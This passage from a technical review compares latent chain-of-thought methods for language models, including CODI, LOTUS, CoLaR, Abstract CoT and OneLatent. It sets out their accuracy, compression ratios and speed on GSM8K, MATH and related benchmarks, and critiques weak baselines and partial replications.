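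Here h is the hidden state at a single position just before the answer. By that position, the teacher's hidden state contains the information it needs from the chain, so a student with the same hidden state should give the same answer. The teacher and student roles train together rather than in stages, as in Coconut, so there is no earlier stage whose training the model could forget.

This target still constrains the latent steps only loosely, because they can hold anything that leads to the right final hidden state. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a target for each step. During training, an auxiliary decoder receives one latent step and predicts the matching step of the written chain. Backpropagating the decoder's errors trains the latent step to carry the information needed for that prediction. The model doesn't use the decoder after training, so answering a question takes no extra computation. Training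 does take more, because the decoder is as large as the main model.

SIM-CoT can also be added to Coconut. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) collects results in which this raises GSM8K accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8% on GPT-2 and from 33.2% to 42.2% on Llama 1B. The SIM-CoT researchers attribute Coconut's trouble on larger models to latent steps that become nearly identical and lose their meaning.

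Both CODI and its SIM-CoT version use six latent steps on GSM8K. A structured trace has about 25 tokens, so the compression ratio is about 4.

### Refining latent steps in parallel

CODI's six latent steps must run one after another. PCCoT and KaVa reduce this delay with Jacobi iteration, a standard way of solving a chain of equations in parallel. The model starts with placeholder vectors at 24 latent positions and updates all of them in a single pass, each using the previous round's value from the position to its left. After three rounds of updates, the first few positions hold the values that step-by-step computation would have produced, and the rest hold approximations.

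PCCoT, like CODI, trains the student to match a single hidden state from the teacher, whereas KaVa trains it to match the teacher's KV cache. KaVa compresses the cache to fit the latent positions, which gives the student a target at each one.

On a structured trace, the compression ratio is close to 1, and the saving is in sequential passes, which fall from about 25 to 3. PCCoT's accuracy peaks at about three rounds and then declines.

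### The gap on larger models

On GPT-2, these methods match the accuracy of the written chain. The table gives GSM8K accuracy after training on structured traces, as listed by Fan and colleagues.

| Model | Written chain | No chain | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | PCCoT | KaVa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7% | 19.1% | 42.0% | 42.6% | 49.5% | not given |
| Llama 1B | 58.4% | 28.8% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
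| Llama 3B | 71.5% | 38.3% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 54.7% | 65.7% |

CODI with SIM-CoT trails the written chain by 0.1 points on GPT-2, 2.3 on Llama 1B and 9.2 on Llama 3B. From Llama 1B to Llama 3B, KaVa's gap grows from 1.9 to 5.8 points and PCCoT's from 4.2 to 16.8. Fan and colleagues took the PCCoT and KaVa scores from other papers, so small differences between columns may come from the training setup. That may also explain why PCCoT appears to beat the written chain by almost seven points on GPT-2, but it is unlikely to explain why the gap grows with model size for all four methods.

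CODI's gain over answering directly (the no-chain column) is almost the same at every size: 22.9 points on GPT-2, 23.9 on Llama 1B and 22.5 on Llama 3B. The gain from writing the chain rises from 23.6 to 29.6 to 33.2 points. CODI therefore falls further behind written chains as models grow because larger models gain more from writing the chain, not because its six latent steps help less.

The trend seems to continue at 8 billion parameters. For *INTACT*, their paper on a different latent method, Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues (2026) trained MUX on Llama 8B. MUX, which packs several text tokens into each latent step, scored 65.4% on GSM8K, while a written-chain model scored 74.2%. The published figures for Llama 3B are 65.0% and 71.5%, so MUX gained only 0.4 points from a model more than twice as large.

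The gap between the written chain and the latent methods also widens with longer chains. With sentence traces on Llama 3B, the written chain scores 68.4%, KaVa 60.0%, CODI 55.9% and PCCoT 47.6%. Compared with structured traces, each latent method loses 5 to 7 points and the written chain loses 3.

### LOTUS

Fan and colleagues published LOTUS in June 2026 to close this gap. They argue that earlier methods either run their latent steps in sequence or give them only an indirect target. LOTUS does neither. It places 150 latent positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, and trains each position to predict a specific token of the written chain.

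In the Bella problem, positions in the first block must predict the tokens of 18\*12=216, positions in the second must predict those of 216-6\*12=144, and positions in the third must predict those of 144/12=12. Leftover positions have no target.

The model reads the question once and stores its keys and values. It then runs all 150 latent positions through its layers together and repeats this six times. Each loop adds the previous loop's output to the starting vectors:

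latents after loop t = f(E + latents after loop t−1)

where f is the whole model and E is the set of learned starting vectors. After the last loop, the model's ordinary output matrix turns each latent position into a probability for every token. The loss is

loss = answer loss + 0.05 × step loss

The step loss is the average of −log P(correct token) over the positions that have a target. The answer loss measures how well the model writes the answer when it can attend to the final latents. At test time the model writes only the answer, without converting the latents to words.

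Training starts with a model that already writes chains of thought. As in Coconut, each stage replaces one more written step with latent positions, and the number of loops increases with the number of blocks.

#### Accuracy and speed

LOTUS scores 44.1% on GPT-2, 57.3% on Llama 1B and 70.0% on Llama 3B. On Llama 3B, it keeps 95% of the gain from writing the chain and scores 1.5 points below the written chain, compared with 9.2 points below for CODI with SIM-CoT. Adding CODI's loss to LOTUS raises the 3B score to 70.6%.

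On the three transfer sets, the 3B model averages 63.9% with LOTUS and 62.1% with the written chain. Most of that lead comes from SVAMP, where LOTUS scores 75.7% and the written chain 71.0%. On Llama 1B, LOTUS scores lower than the written chain on SVAMP, 60.9% to 65.7%, so it does not have a consistent advantage on new problems.

Fan and colleagues timed the 3B models on an Nvidia H100 GPU, one question at a time. Thought time covers only the reasoning, while total time also includes reading the question and writing the answer.

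| Method | Positions used for reasoning | Sequential passes | Thought time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | about 25 | about 25 | 339 ms | 384 ms |
| CODI | 6 | 6 | 88 ms | 135 ms |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 6 | 6 | 163 ms | 251 ms |
| LOTUS | 150 | 6 | 133 ms | 181 ms |

LOTUS cuts thought time by a factor of 2.5 and total time by a factor of 2.1. It uses six times as many positions as the written chain has tokens, so it would count as an expansion by compression ratio. All of these positions go through the model repeatedly, so LOTUS reduces waiting time but uses more computation.

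CODI is faster than LOTUS, with a 3.8-fold cut in thought time. SIM-CoT looks slower only because it ran with separate adapter weights, which slowed every phase, including reading the question. Merging those weights into the model is routine and would probably bring its speed close to CODI's. LOTUS's speed advantage over SIM-CoT is therefore an artifact of this setup, and only its accuracy advantage matters.

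With sentence traces, LOTUS scores 68.1% and the written chain 68.4%. Thought time falls from 964 ms to 141 ms, which Fan and colleagues report as a 6.9-fold speedup. If the other phases take as long as before, total time falls about 5-fold. The saving is larger with these wordier steps because LOTUS runs one loop for each of up to six written steps, however many tokens a step takes. A chain with more steps would presumably need more loops.

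#### Which parts matter

Fan and colleagues trained separate 3B models with fewer loops or narrower blocks. They also changed the number of loops in the finished six-loop model at test time.

| Loops | Trained with this number | Trained with six, changed at test time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not given | 22.7% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 68.7% |
| 6 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
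| 7 | not given | 69.3% |

Accuracy rises steeply with the number of loops in both columns, but the training column probably exaggerates the effect. A model trained with two loops scores 14.6%, far below the 38.3% of a model that answers directly, and also below the six-loop model when it stops after two. A lack of depth can't fully explain that score, so training probably went badly at low loop counts.

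Block width matters less once it passes a low threshold. Accuracy is 49.7% with one position per block, 67.5% with five, 68.4% with ten and 70.0% with 25, with no further gain at 30. Going from 6 to 300 positions at test time adds only 30 ms of latency, because the GPU processes them together.

The looped design accounts for much of the improvement over earlier methods. Trained with the answer loss alone, it scores 63.3%, slightly above CODI with SIM-CoT. Adding CODI's hidden-state target raises this to 64.4%, and the token targets raise it to 70.0%. A SIM-CoT-style auxiliary decoder scores about the same at 3B (69.9%), but on GPT-2 it scores 35.5%, compared with 44.1% for the direct targets.

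#### What the latents contain

Because each position has a token as its target, researchers can read the latents through the output matrix. The most likely token is correct at 70.9% of positions on GSM8K test questions. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she uses three, then four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The first three blocks begin with 3+4=7, 16-7=9 and 9\*2=18, a valid solution that splits the steps differently from the reference.

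Because each position's token is predicted without knowing its neighbors' tokens, the predictions could in principle mix two valid solutions. Fan and colleagues rely on the answer loss to prevent this, because it rewards sets of latents that together lead to the right answer. Without that loss, the correct token ranks first at only 9.1% of positions. This is surprisingly low, since the remaining loss trains the model to make exactly this prediction. They attribute the result to the missing link between blocks but don't test that explanation separately.

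The latents can also hold parts of a solution that was not in the training data. In one question, a bus driver works two hours a day, driving at 12 km/h for three days and at 9 km/h for two, and the task is to find the total distance for the week. The training solution adds up the hours first. Another valid solution uses the daily distances, 24 and 18 km. At one latent position, 24 was the most likely token, with a probability of 0.77. Across 341 questions of this kind, 64.0% of the numbers that appear only in the alternative solution were among the top five tokens at some latent position. The questions themselves were in the training data, so these results provide little evidence about unfamiliar problems.

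Readable steps don't guarantee a correct answer. In a problem about a restarted download, the latents contained the needed values 80, 40, 100 and 20, but the model output 180 instead of 160.

### How far the LOTUS result extends

Tire and colleagues ran the LOTUS code on Qwen2.5-3B and found a much larger gap between LOTUS and a written-chain model. LOTUS scored 66.7% on GSM8K and 17.9% on GSM-Hard, while the written-chain model scored 74.8% and 34.6%. They trained for seven epochs and Fan and colleagues for 30, so this was not a full replication. The schedule adds one block per epoch after the first, so the Qwen model had all six blocks for only its last epoch, while the original had them for 24. It is therefore unclear whether LOTUS reaches parity on other model families with full training.

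The baseline on Llama 1B also looks low. Fan and colleagues list 58.4% for the written chain, while Yerram and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both report almost 62%, and Tire and colleagues quote 61.6%. Against 61.6%, LOTUS is 4.3 points behind at 1B instead of 1.1.

A larger problem is that structured traces are a weak form of written reasoning for a 3B model. Tire and colleagues found that the unmodified Llama 3B scores 75.8% on GSM8K when it writes its own solution, or 71.6% with its chat formatting. After fine-tuning on full worked solutions, it scores 82.9%. LOTUS therefore matches a written-chain model that already trades accuracy for short output.

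Most of the time saving also comes from switching to short structured traces. The unmodified model writes 261 tokens per problem and takes 4,180 ms. On the same type of GPU, the model trained on structured traces takes 384 ms and LOTUS takes 181 ms. Short traces therefore make the model roughly 11 times as fast, and latent reasoning then roughly doubles its speed, though the two groups may have used different software.

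The chains also have few steps. Six blocks are enough for 99% of the problems in GSM8K-Aug, and among problems with at least two steps, only 8.3% have five or more. When a chain has more than six steps, LOTUS writes the rest as text. Fan and colleagues tested LOTUS only on grade-school mathematics and on models of up to 3 billion parameters. They leave other subjects and an adjustable number of blocks and loops to future work.

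## Packing several text tokens into one

Coconut and CODI use six latent steps for every question, whether its written chain has 10 tokens or 60. Other methods compress at a fixed rate, such as one latent step for every five text tokens, so longer chains get more steps. Researchers can vary the rate to measure how much accuracy falls at each level of compression.

### Generating a fraction of the hidden states

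Cheng and Van Durme (2024) described a method of this kind in *Compressed Chain of Thought*, which appeared the same month as Coconut. They run a model over a question and its full written chain, then keep the hidden states at a small share of the chain's positions, such as one in ten. A copy of the model learns to generate those hidden states from the question alone. Each latent step takes as input the previous step's hidden state from a middle layer, whereas Coconut uses the last layer. A second copy learns to write the answer from the question and the latent steps, and a small classifier learns when to stop.

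They trained Llama 2 7B on about 9,000 GSM8K problems with solutions in sentences, and timed it on an A100 GPU.

| Version | Text tokens per extra position | GSM8K accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 1 | 31.5% | 8.10 s |
| Compressed chain | 10 | 17.9% | 0.78 s |
| Compressed chain | 20 | 15.1% | 0.49 s |
| Pause tokens | 10 | 9.9% | 0.37 s |
| Pause tokens | 20 | 9.2% | 0.35 s |
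| No chain | none | 8.9% | 0.33 s |

At a compression ratio of 10, the model answers about 10 times as fast as with a written chain of thought. It retains 57% of the written chain's accuracy, but only 40% of the chain's gain over answering directly. Blank pause tokens add at most one point of accuracy, so the content of the latent steps matters here.

Another experiment helps locate the loss by giving the answer-writing model the true hidden states from the written chain. The model lost no accuracy, even with very few of these states, so a few vectors can hold what the answer requires. However, those vectors had been computed with the finished calculation available, and the hard part is producing them without it.

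Generating more latent steps raises accuracy only up to about one step per five text tokens. Cheng and Van Durme suspect that this is because each step passes its errors on to the next. Accuracy also depends heavily on which layer's state is fed back. At a ratio of 20, using layer 3 or layer 31 instead of layer 15 gave accuracies of 8.7% and 9.2%, about the same as with no chain.

### Several speeds from one model

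The compressed chain above needs separate training for each rate. CoLaR, the method of Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, lets one model work at several. It takes each group of c consecutive tokens in the written chain and merges their input embeddings into one vector:

merged embedding = (e₁ + … + e_c) / √c

Dividing the sum of c embeddings by √c keeps the merged vector on the same scale as ordinary embeddings. If the embeddings are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², their sum has variance cσ², and dividing by √c restores it to σ². A plain average would have variance σ²/c, so the inputs would shrink as c rose. Using the plain average instead lowered mean accuracy by 2.2 points at c = 2 and 3.4 points at c = 5.

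A small added network, the latent head, predicts a mean and standard deviation for the next merged embedding, and the software samples a vector from that distribution. The model's ordinary output layer learns to predict one randomly chosen token from the next group and to signal when the reasoning should end. Training is much faster than Coconut's because the merged embeddings come directly from the written chain, so the model can process them in parallel.

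Each training step picks the rate c at random from 1 to 5, and the user sets c in the prompt at test time. The model can handle whole-number rates that were skipped in training, but not fractions such as 1.5 or rates above the training maximum.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dense States*, kept this merging rule but replaced the latent head to make latent steps easier to inspect. Their version, LSTR, builds each new vector from a linear map plus at most 128 active features out of about 33,000. Switching off LSTR's ten most active features at every step lowers GSM8K accuracy by 16.5 points, compared with 3.0 points for CoLaR's ten most active dimensions.

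The table gives accuracy on Llama 1B, with the mean length of the reasoning in brackets.

| Test set | Written chain | CoLaR, c = 2 | LSTR, c = 2 | CoLaR, c = 5 | LSTR, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.4% (25.6) | 40.1% (12.7) | 40.2% (13.2) | 26.8% (5.6) | 29.5% (5.7) |
| GSM-Hard | 11.9% (34.2) | 9.1% (14.0) | 8.8% (18.5) | 5.9% (6.5) | 6.3% (6.8) |
| SVAMP | 59.8% (12.1) | 54.9% (6.1) | 53.9% (6.5) | 48.4% (3.0) | 49.2% (3.0) |
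| MultiArith | 93.2% (13.7) | 91.3% (7.4) | 90.5% (7.4) | 86.4% (3.2) | 88.2% (3.2) |
| Average | 53.6% (21.4) | 48.8% (10.0) | 48.4% (11.4) | 41.7% (4.6) | 43.3% (4.7) |

LSTR leads CoLaR by 1.6 points at a factor of 5 and trails it by 0.4 at a factor of 2, where it also takes more steps. The CoLaR figures in the LSTR paper match those of Tan and colleagues to the last digit, so Wang and colleagues probably copied them instead of retraining the model. Both groups stopped training after 50 epochs or 12 hours but used different hardware, which alone could explain a gap this small. LSTR is slower per step. In the LSTR paper's timings, the reasoning takes 237 ms as text, 141 ms with LSTR and about 114 ms with CoLaR at a factor of 2.

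Tan and colleagues report that CoLaR beats Coconut by 14.1 points, but their versions of the earlier methods are weak. Coconut gets 23.1% on GSM8K in their setup, while other groups got about 36% with the same base model. Their rebuilt CODI gets 13.3%, compared with the published 52.7%. Their written chain-of-thought baseline is also low, at 49.4% instead of roughly 60%. CODI compresses the chain almost as much as CoLaR does at a factor of 5 and, going by the published scores, retains about 90% of the written chain's accuracy, compared with 54% for CoLaR.

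### CoLaR on harder problems

Because the latent head produces a distribution, the model can sample several latent chains for one question, and reinforcement learning can reward those that lead to a correct answer. Tan and colleagues divide each reward among the steps in the chain, so each step in a shorter correct chain gets a larger share.

On MATH, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 8.9% to 14.3% and cut its latent steps from 57 to 10. The written chain scored 23.5% with 209 tokens. Without the spreading, the model always ran to the limit of 128 steps and scored 13.8%, so ten steps worked as well as 128. Even the ten may have contributed little, because there is no model without a chain for comparison.

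The results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama are much better. After reinforcement learning, CoLaR scored 52.4% on MATH500 with 17.6 steps, while the written chain scored 54.6% with 168 tokens. On GPQA, CoLaR scored 37.5% with 66.7 steps, compared with 35.7% with 216 tokens for the written chain. However, the written-chain model had no reinforcement learning, which might have improved it too. Before reinforcement learning, CoLaR retained 84% of the written chain's accuracy on MATH500 at a compression ratio of 2.5.

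Wang and colleagues got far worse results on the full MATH test at similar ratios. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the written chain scored 24.1%, CoLaR 8.0% and LSTR 10.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the scores were 35.2%, 16.5% and 15.9%. CoLaR and LSTR therefore kept between 33% and 47% of the written chain's accuracy. The Llama baseline is less than half that of Tan and colleagues, and the choice of test questions can't explain so large a difference. The training setup probably matters as much as the compression, and it is hard to say how much accuracy a model loses on MATH when its reasoning is compressed by a factor of 2.

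### Codes that are not words

A model can also reason in discrete codes, which are new vocabulary entries that have no meaning in any human language. It picks a code the same way it picks a word and reads it back through an embedding, so each code is still a token.

In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) get their codes from a VQ-VAE, a network that compresses data into entries from a fixed list. An encoder turns each block of 16 text tokens into a vector, then replaces that vector with the nearest of 1,024 code vectors. A decoder learns to rebuild the text from the codes and the question. The researchers then fine-tune a language model on reasoning chains that begin in codes and continue in words, randomly varying the length of the coded part.

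The 16-to-1 rate applies only to the coded part. Whole chains became 17% shorter on average, a compression ratio of 1.2. That would mean codes replaced just under a fifth of the text. Accuracy rose by 4.2 points on MATH with Llama 1B and by 4.1 points on GSM8K with Llama 3B. The largest gain, 13.3 points with Llama 8B, amounts to four more correct answers on a 30-question test.

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) replace the whole chain of thought with new tokens. Their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds 64 reserved tokens to the vocabulary and lets the model write up to 128 of them before its response. The new tokens start with random embeddings, so the model has to learn a use for them.

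Training begins with sequences that contain the question, a written chain, a string of reserved tokens and the response. In the first round, the string is random. The reserved tokens can attend to the written chain but the response can't, so the response can get information from the chain only through the hidden states at the reserved positions. Next, the model generates its own strings from the question alone and trains on those with the correct response. After three rounds of this warm-up, reinforcement learning favors strings that lead to responses a separate model rates highly.

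The written-chain model in the table also went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the comparison is fairer than CoLaR's. HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and AlpacaEval scores show how often a judge model prefers the response to a reference. The numbers in brackets are mean output tokens.

| Model | Test | Written chain | Reserved tokens | Output reduction |
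|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Micro (3B) | MATH500 | 73.8% (1,587) | 74.4% (153) | 10.4× |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | 91.2% (1,523) | 89.8% (141) | 10.8× |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 92.6% (1,671) | 90.8% (144) | 11.6× |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH500 | 95.0% (1,832) | 94.6% (167) | 11.0× |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 58.1 (735) | 58.8 (171) | 4.3× |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval | 58.4% (496) | 60.8% (225) | 2.2× |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 51.5% (1,382) | 50.5% (174) | 7.9× |
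| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 25.6% (9,343) | 24.4% (3,438) | 2.7× |

An earlier version of the work, *Learning Efficient Latent Reasoning with Abstract Chain-of-Thought*, reported reductions of up to 12× on Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Granite model.

Much of the saving on MATH500 comes from dropping the reasoning chains rather than from the reserved tokens. Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on responses without the chains before them, scored 85.8% with 394 tokens, a 4.2-fold cut in output. The reserved tokens cut output another 2.7-fold while adding 5 points of accuracy, 2.8 of which came from reinforcement learning. Without reinforcement learning, the method scored 88.0% with 173 tokens, slightly below the 88.6% that iCoT reached with 169 by deleting the chain gradually. The reserved tokens beat iCoT by 1.6 to 2.0 points on the two smaller models and trail it by 0.4 on the 32B one. Ramji and colleagues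 don't report iCoT with reinforcement learning, a comparison that would show whether the reserved tokens are necessary.

On AIME, the model still does most of its reasoning in text. It can write at most 128 reserved tokens, so at least 3,310 of its 3,438 tokens are ordinary text. The accuracy figures are also close. They are consistent with three runs over 30 problems, which would mean the written-chain model got 23 of 90 right, the reserved-token model 22 and the unmodified Qwen3-8B 21. All the Qwen models ran with "thinking mode" off, so the baseline is not Qwen's usual long-reasoning setting.

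The reserved tokens affect the answers. Shuffling them lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the level of the unmodified model, and cutting them off after 32 lowered it to 84.6%. But the written-chain model still scored 80.8% when its chain was cut off after 32 tokens. MATH500 seems to be a lenient test of compression for a model this strong, because the model can solve most of the problems with little of the chain.

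### One latent token for a whole chain

*OneLatent* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compresses the reasoning chain into a single latent token, the most compression possible without removing the chain. During training, the method renders each written chain as an image and passes it through DeepSeek-OCR, a model for reading text in images. The final hidden state becomes the target for the latent token. The last stage of training drops this target and uses only the answers. At test time, the model uses no images and takes one latent step before it answers.

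Lv and colleagues report that average output fell 11-fold, from 74.6 to 6.8 tokens, while accuracy fell by an average of 2.21 points. The accuracy average combines large losses and large gains.

| Test set | No chain | Written chain | OneLatent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.8% | 40.5% | 24.8% |
| GSM-Hard | 1.4% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| SVAMP | 5.0% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| ProntoQA | 91.0% | 94.5% | 99.8% |
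| ProsQA | 60.4% | 76.2% | 97.8% |
| Average | 32.7% | 54.9% | 52.7% |

On the three arithmetic sets, OneLatent loses 12.6 points on average and retains 63% of the written chain's accuracy. On the two logic sets, it gains 13.5 points. Its overall result could therefore be a large loss or a large gain, depending on the mix of tests.

The logic gains may have little to do with the latent token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that latent models often give the same answers on both logic datasets without their latent steps, and Lv and colleagues don't report results for a model trained the same way without the latent token.

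The peak ratio of 87.4 comes from a version of ProntoQA in which a language model padded the chains with extra steps until they averaged about 785 tokens, while OneLatent's output was 9 tokens. On the original ProntoQA, the written chain model outputs 121 tokens and the ratio is about 12. A model that answers ProntoQA directly outputs 9.5 tokens, so it would reach a ratio of 83 against the padded chains with no reasoning. The accuracy comparison for the padded sets is also doubtful, because the "CoT baseline" scores of 99.8% and 97.8% are identical to OneLatent's scores on the original sets, where the written chain model scored 94.5% and 76.2%.

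The paper measures efficiency as accuracy divided by output tokens. Based on the average figures, the written chain scores 0.74, the model with no chain 5.7, and OneLatent 7.8. By this metric, answering without any reasoning is nearly eight times as efficient as writing out the chain, even though it lowers average accuracy from 54.9% to 32.7%.

### Where the curve bends

GSM8K is the one test that most of these methods share. The table lists their results in order of compression, counting only the reasoning.

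| Method | Base model | Compression ratio | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTR | Llama 1B | 1.9 | 81% |
| CoLaR | Llama 1B | 2.0 | 81% |
| LSTR | Llama 1B | 4.5 | 60% |
| CoLaR | Llama 1B | 4.6 | 54% |
| Compressed Chain of Thought | Llama 2 7B | 10 | 57% |
| Compressed Chain of Thought | Llama 2 7B | 20 | 48% |
| OneLatent | DeepSeek-OCR | about 29 | 61% |

Accuracy falls quickly as the compression ratio rises to about 5, then levels off. The leveling off is only a rough pattern because the models and training chains differ, but CoLaR's results come from a single model and show the early decline clearly. Its accuracy drops 9.3 points when 25.6 text tokens are reduced to 12.7 latent steps, or 0.7 points per position removed. It drops another 13.3 points when the 12.7 steps are reduced to 5.6, or 1.9 points per position removed.

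The structure of the chains suggests why. An expression such as 18\*12=216 has about five tokens. At a factor of 2, the numbers to multiply and their product mostly fall into different latent steps, so the model can process the numbers before it computes the product. At a factor of 5, one latent step may have to hold the whole expression, and the model must set up the multiplication and compute the product in the same pass. At higher factors, a single step has to cover several calculations that depend on each other. Models then probably solve the problems that need little intermediate work and miss most of the others, whatever the exact factor.

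The location of the bend varies by method and test. CODI's 90% at a ratio of about 4 is well above this curve, so better training can move the bend. With reserved tokens, Qwen3-8B retains 98% on MATH500 while cutting output 11.6-fold, mainly because much of its written reasoning isn't needed for the answer. Almost everything in a structured trace is needed, so compression starts to remove necessary calculations at a much lower ratio.

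### Why exact numbers suffer first

Compression lowers accuracy proportionally more on GSM-Hard, where the numbers are larger, than on GSM8K. CoLaR at a compression factor of 5 retains 49% of the written chain's accuracy on GSM-Hard and 54% on GSM8K. OneLatent retains 41% and 61%, respectively.

One explanation is that writing a number down removes small errors. Suppose that a model's hidden state is slightly off but still gives 216 the highest score. The model writes 216, and the next step reads the exact embedding of 216. A latent step passes on the slightly wrong vector instead. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, put this into an equation. If each step adds random noise with variance σ² to each of the d numbers in the vector, and stretches existing errors by a factor L, then after M steps

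expected squared error = dσ² × (1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²)

With L = 1.2, the error after six steps is 18 times the single-step error. With L = 0.8, it never exceeds 2.8 times the single-step error. Real models don't scale every error equally, so the equation is only an illustration. Writing a number down also can't fix a large error. If the model writes 215, every later step starts from the wrong number.

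Accumulated noise could explain why Cheng and Van Durme saw no benefit from extra latent steps beyond a certain point. It can't explain the downward slope of CoLaR's curve, because stronger compression leaves fewer steps over which noise can build up. The more likely cause there is the amount of information each step has to hold. CoLaR merges token embeddings by summing them, which loses their order. Llama splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so if both groups of 123456 fall into one latent step, their sum is identical to that of 456123. The model would have to recover the order from the rest of the problem.

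Discrete codes avoid the noise but carry limited information. A code chosen from 1,024 options carries 10 bits, barely enough to specify a three-digit number. The hidden states at that position can hold more, and later steps can attend to them, but the code itself can't spell out a calculation. *Token Assorted* leaves the later part of the chain in text, where the model can still write exact numbers.

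Logic questions require less precision than arithmetic because the model only has to choose between two answers. An approximate vector is good enough if it is closer to the right concept than to the wrong one, whereas an arithmetic answer that is off by one is wrong.

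## What happens when the written chain is long

Most results so far come from written chains of under 100 tokens. Yerram and colleagues tested latent methods on increasingly long chains, up to realistic traces of several hundred tokens. On Llama 1B, the two methods tested at every length retained 81% to 89% of the written chain's accuracy on short chains, but only 31% to 42% on long ones.

### Direct and indirect supervision

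Yerram and colleagues classify latent methods by how training uses the written chain. In indirectly supervised methods such as Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT, the latent steps are the model's own hidden states, and the chain affects them only through something computed later. In directly supervised methods such as CoLaR, the latent steps come directly from the written chain's tokens, so a longer chain produces more latent steps.

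Yerram and colleagues' own method, C-MTP, is a direct one. It cuts the chain into spans of s tokens and averages the embeddings in each span:

zᵢ = (sum of the embeddings in span i) / s

CoLaR's latent head predicts a distribution over vectors. C-MTP instead predicts the tokens that make up the next span, which is closer to what a language model already does:

loss = −Σᵢ Σ log P(token in span i | question, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) − log P(answer | question, all z)

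C-MTP adds a small network that turns one hidden state into s vectors, and the ordinary output matrix converts each vector into probabilities for one token. At test time, the model picks s tokens, averages their embeddings and takes the result as its next input. It stops when one of the picked tokens is the end marker. C-MTP produces real tokens at every step, so researchers can read them. But it picks the tokens in each step separately, so none of them can depend on the others in that step.

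### Results on three kinds of trace

The table gives accuracy, with the mean number of tokens or latent steps in brackets. C-MTP uses spans of two tokens, and the MATH rows show CODI at its best setting.

| Problems and traces | Model | Written chain | CODI | C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, structured | Llama 1B | 61.9% (27) | 53.0% (6) | 53.3% (12) |
| GSM8K, sentences | Llama 1B | 53.7% (70) | 47.8% (6) | 43.5% (34) |
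| MATH, realistic | Llama 1B | 23.8% (350) | 9.9% (10) | 7.4% (164) |
| MATH, realistic | Qwen 1.5B | 52.8% (547) | 14.5% (10) | 14.2% (272) |

CODI is little affected when the written chain uses more words for the same calculations. Its compression ratio rises from 4.5 on structured traces to 12 on sentences, yet it retains 89% of the written chain's accuracy, up from 86%. CODI's training doesn't require it to reproduce the wording. C-MTP, which has to predict every word, retains 81%, down from 86%. At a compression factor of 2, CoLaR retains 44%, down from 67%.

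On MATH, C-MTP only halves the number of positions but loses more than two thirds of the accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning had already cut the length of Llama's output by more than half with almost no loss of accuracy.

The last two rows use different problems as well as different traces, so the study can't separate the effect of long text from that of harder mathematics. Realistic traces for GSM8K problems, or very terse ones for MATH, would have helped to tell the two effects apart.

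The MATH results also lack a comparison with a model trained to answer without a chain. Chang, Liu and colleagues (*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, 2026) trained such a model from a 2-billion-parameter Qwen, and it scored 20.8% on MATH500. The models and test questions differ, but CODI's 14.5% on Qwen 1.5B may be no better than answering without a chain.

### Errors that spread through exact expressions

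Yerram and colleagues attribute much of the loss to compounding errors. On sentence traces, C-MTP mostly gets the words right but makes errors in the expressions, especially when a span boundary splits one. Its mistakes include 3\*3=99 and 3\*2=6.67. In both, the model had to output two tokens where the result needed only one, and the extra token became part of the number.

A mistake can also be a wrong operation. In the problem about Janet's 16 eggs, C-MTP correctly subtracts the three she eats and gets 13. It then multiplies 13 by the four she bakes with, gets 52, and continues with 52-16=36 and 36\*2=72. The arithmetic in each step is right, but the answer should be 18.

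Such mistakes matter more in longer chains. If each latent step had a 1% chance of an error that the model couldn't repair, a chain of 12 steps would avoid such errors 89% of the time and a chain of 164 steps only 19% of the time. (These are C-MTP's mean lengths on structured traces and on MATH with Llama.) Written chains have even more steps, so the model must either make far fewer errors per step or recover from more of them.

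Yerram and colleagues also point out that C-MTP reads correct earlier steps during training but its own imperfect ones at test time. A model fine-tuned on written chains has the same mismatch, so this can't explain the gap by itself. The mismatch probably hurts C-MTP more because C-MTP makes more errors to begin with.

Results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, give some support to the idea that latent methods struggle most with exact tokens. With Qwen 1.5B, C-MTP scored 70.7% with two-token spans and 71.0% with five-token spans. On structured GSM8K traces with Llama 1B, going from two-token to four-token spans cut accuracy from 53.3% to 40.7%. CODI scored 77.1% on CommonsenseQA with 6 latent steps, compared with 74.4% for the written chain with 79 tokens. These results again include no model without a chain, so they don't rule out that the questions need little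 reasoning.

All the direct evidence for compounding errors comes from C-MTP, because its steps are readable, unlike CODI's. CODI may fail on MATH for reasons other than compounding errors.

### Step budgets and latent steps that grow alike

CODI's fixed number of latent steps does not seem to be the main reason for its low accuracy on long chains, even though using ten steps in place of 547 tokens is a compression ratio of about 55. Going from 10 to 20 steps lowered accuracy from 9.9% to 7.9% on Llama and from 14.5% to 13.0% on Qwen. Using six steps also gave lower accuracy than ten, at 8.5% on Llama and 12.4% on Qwen.

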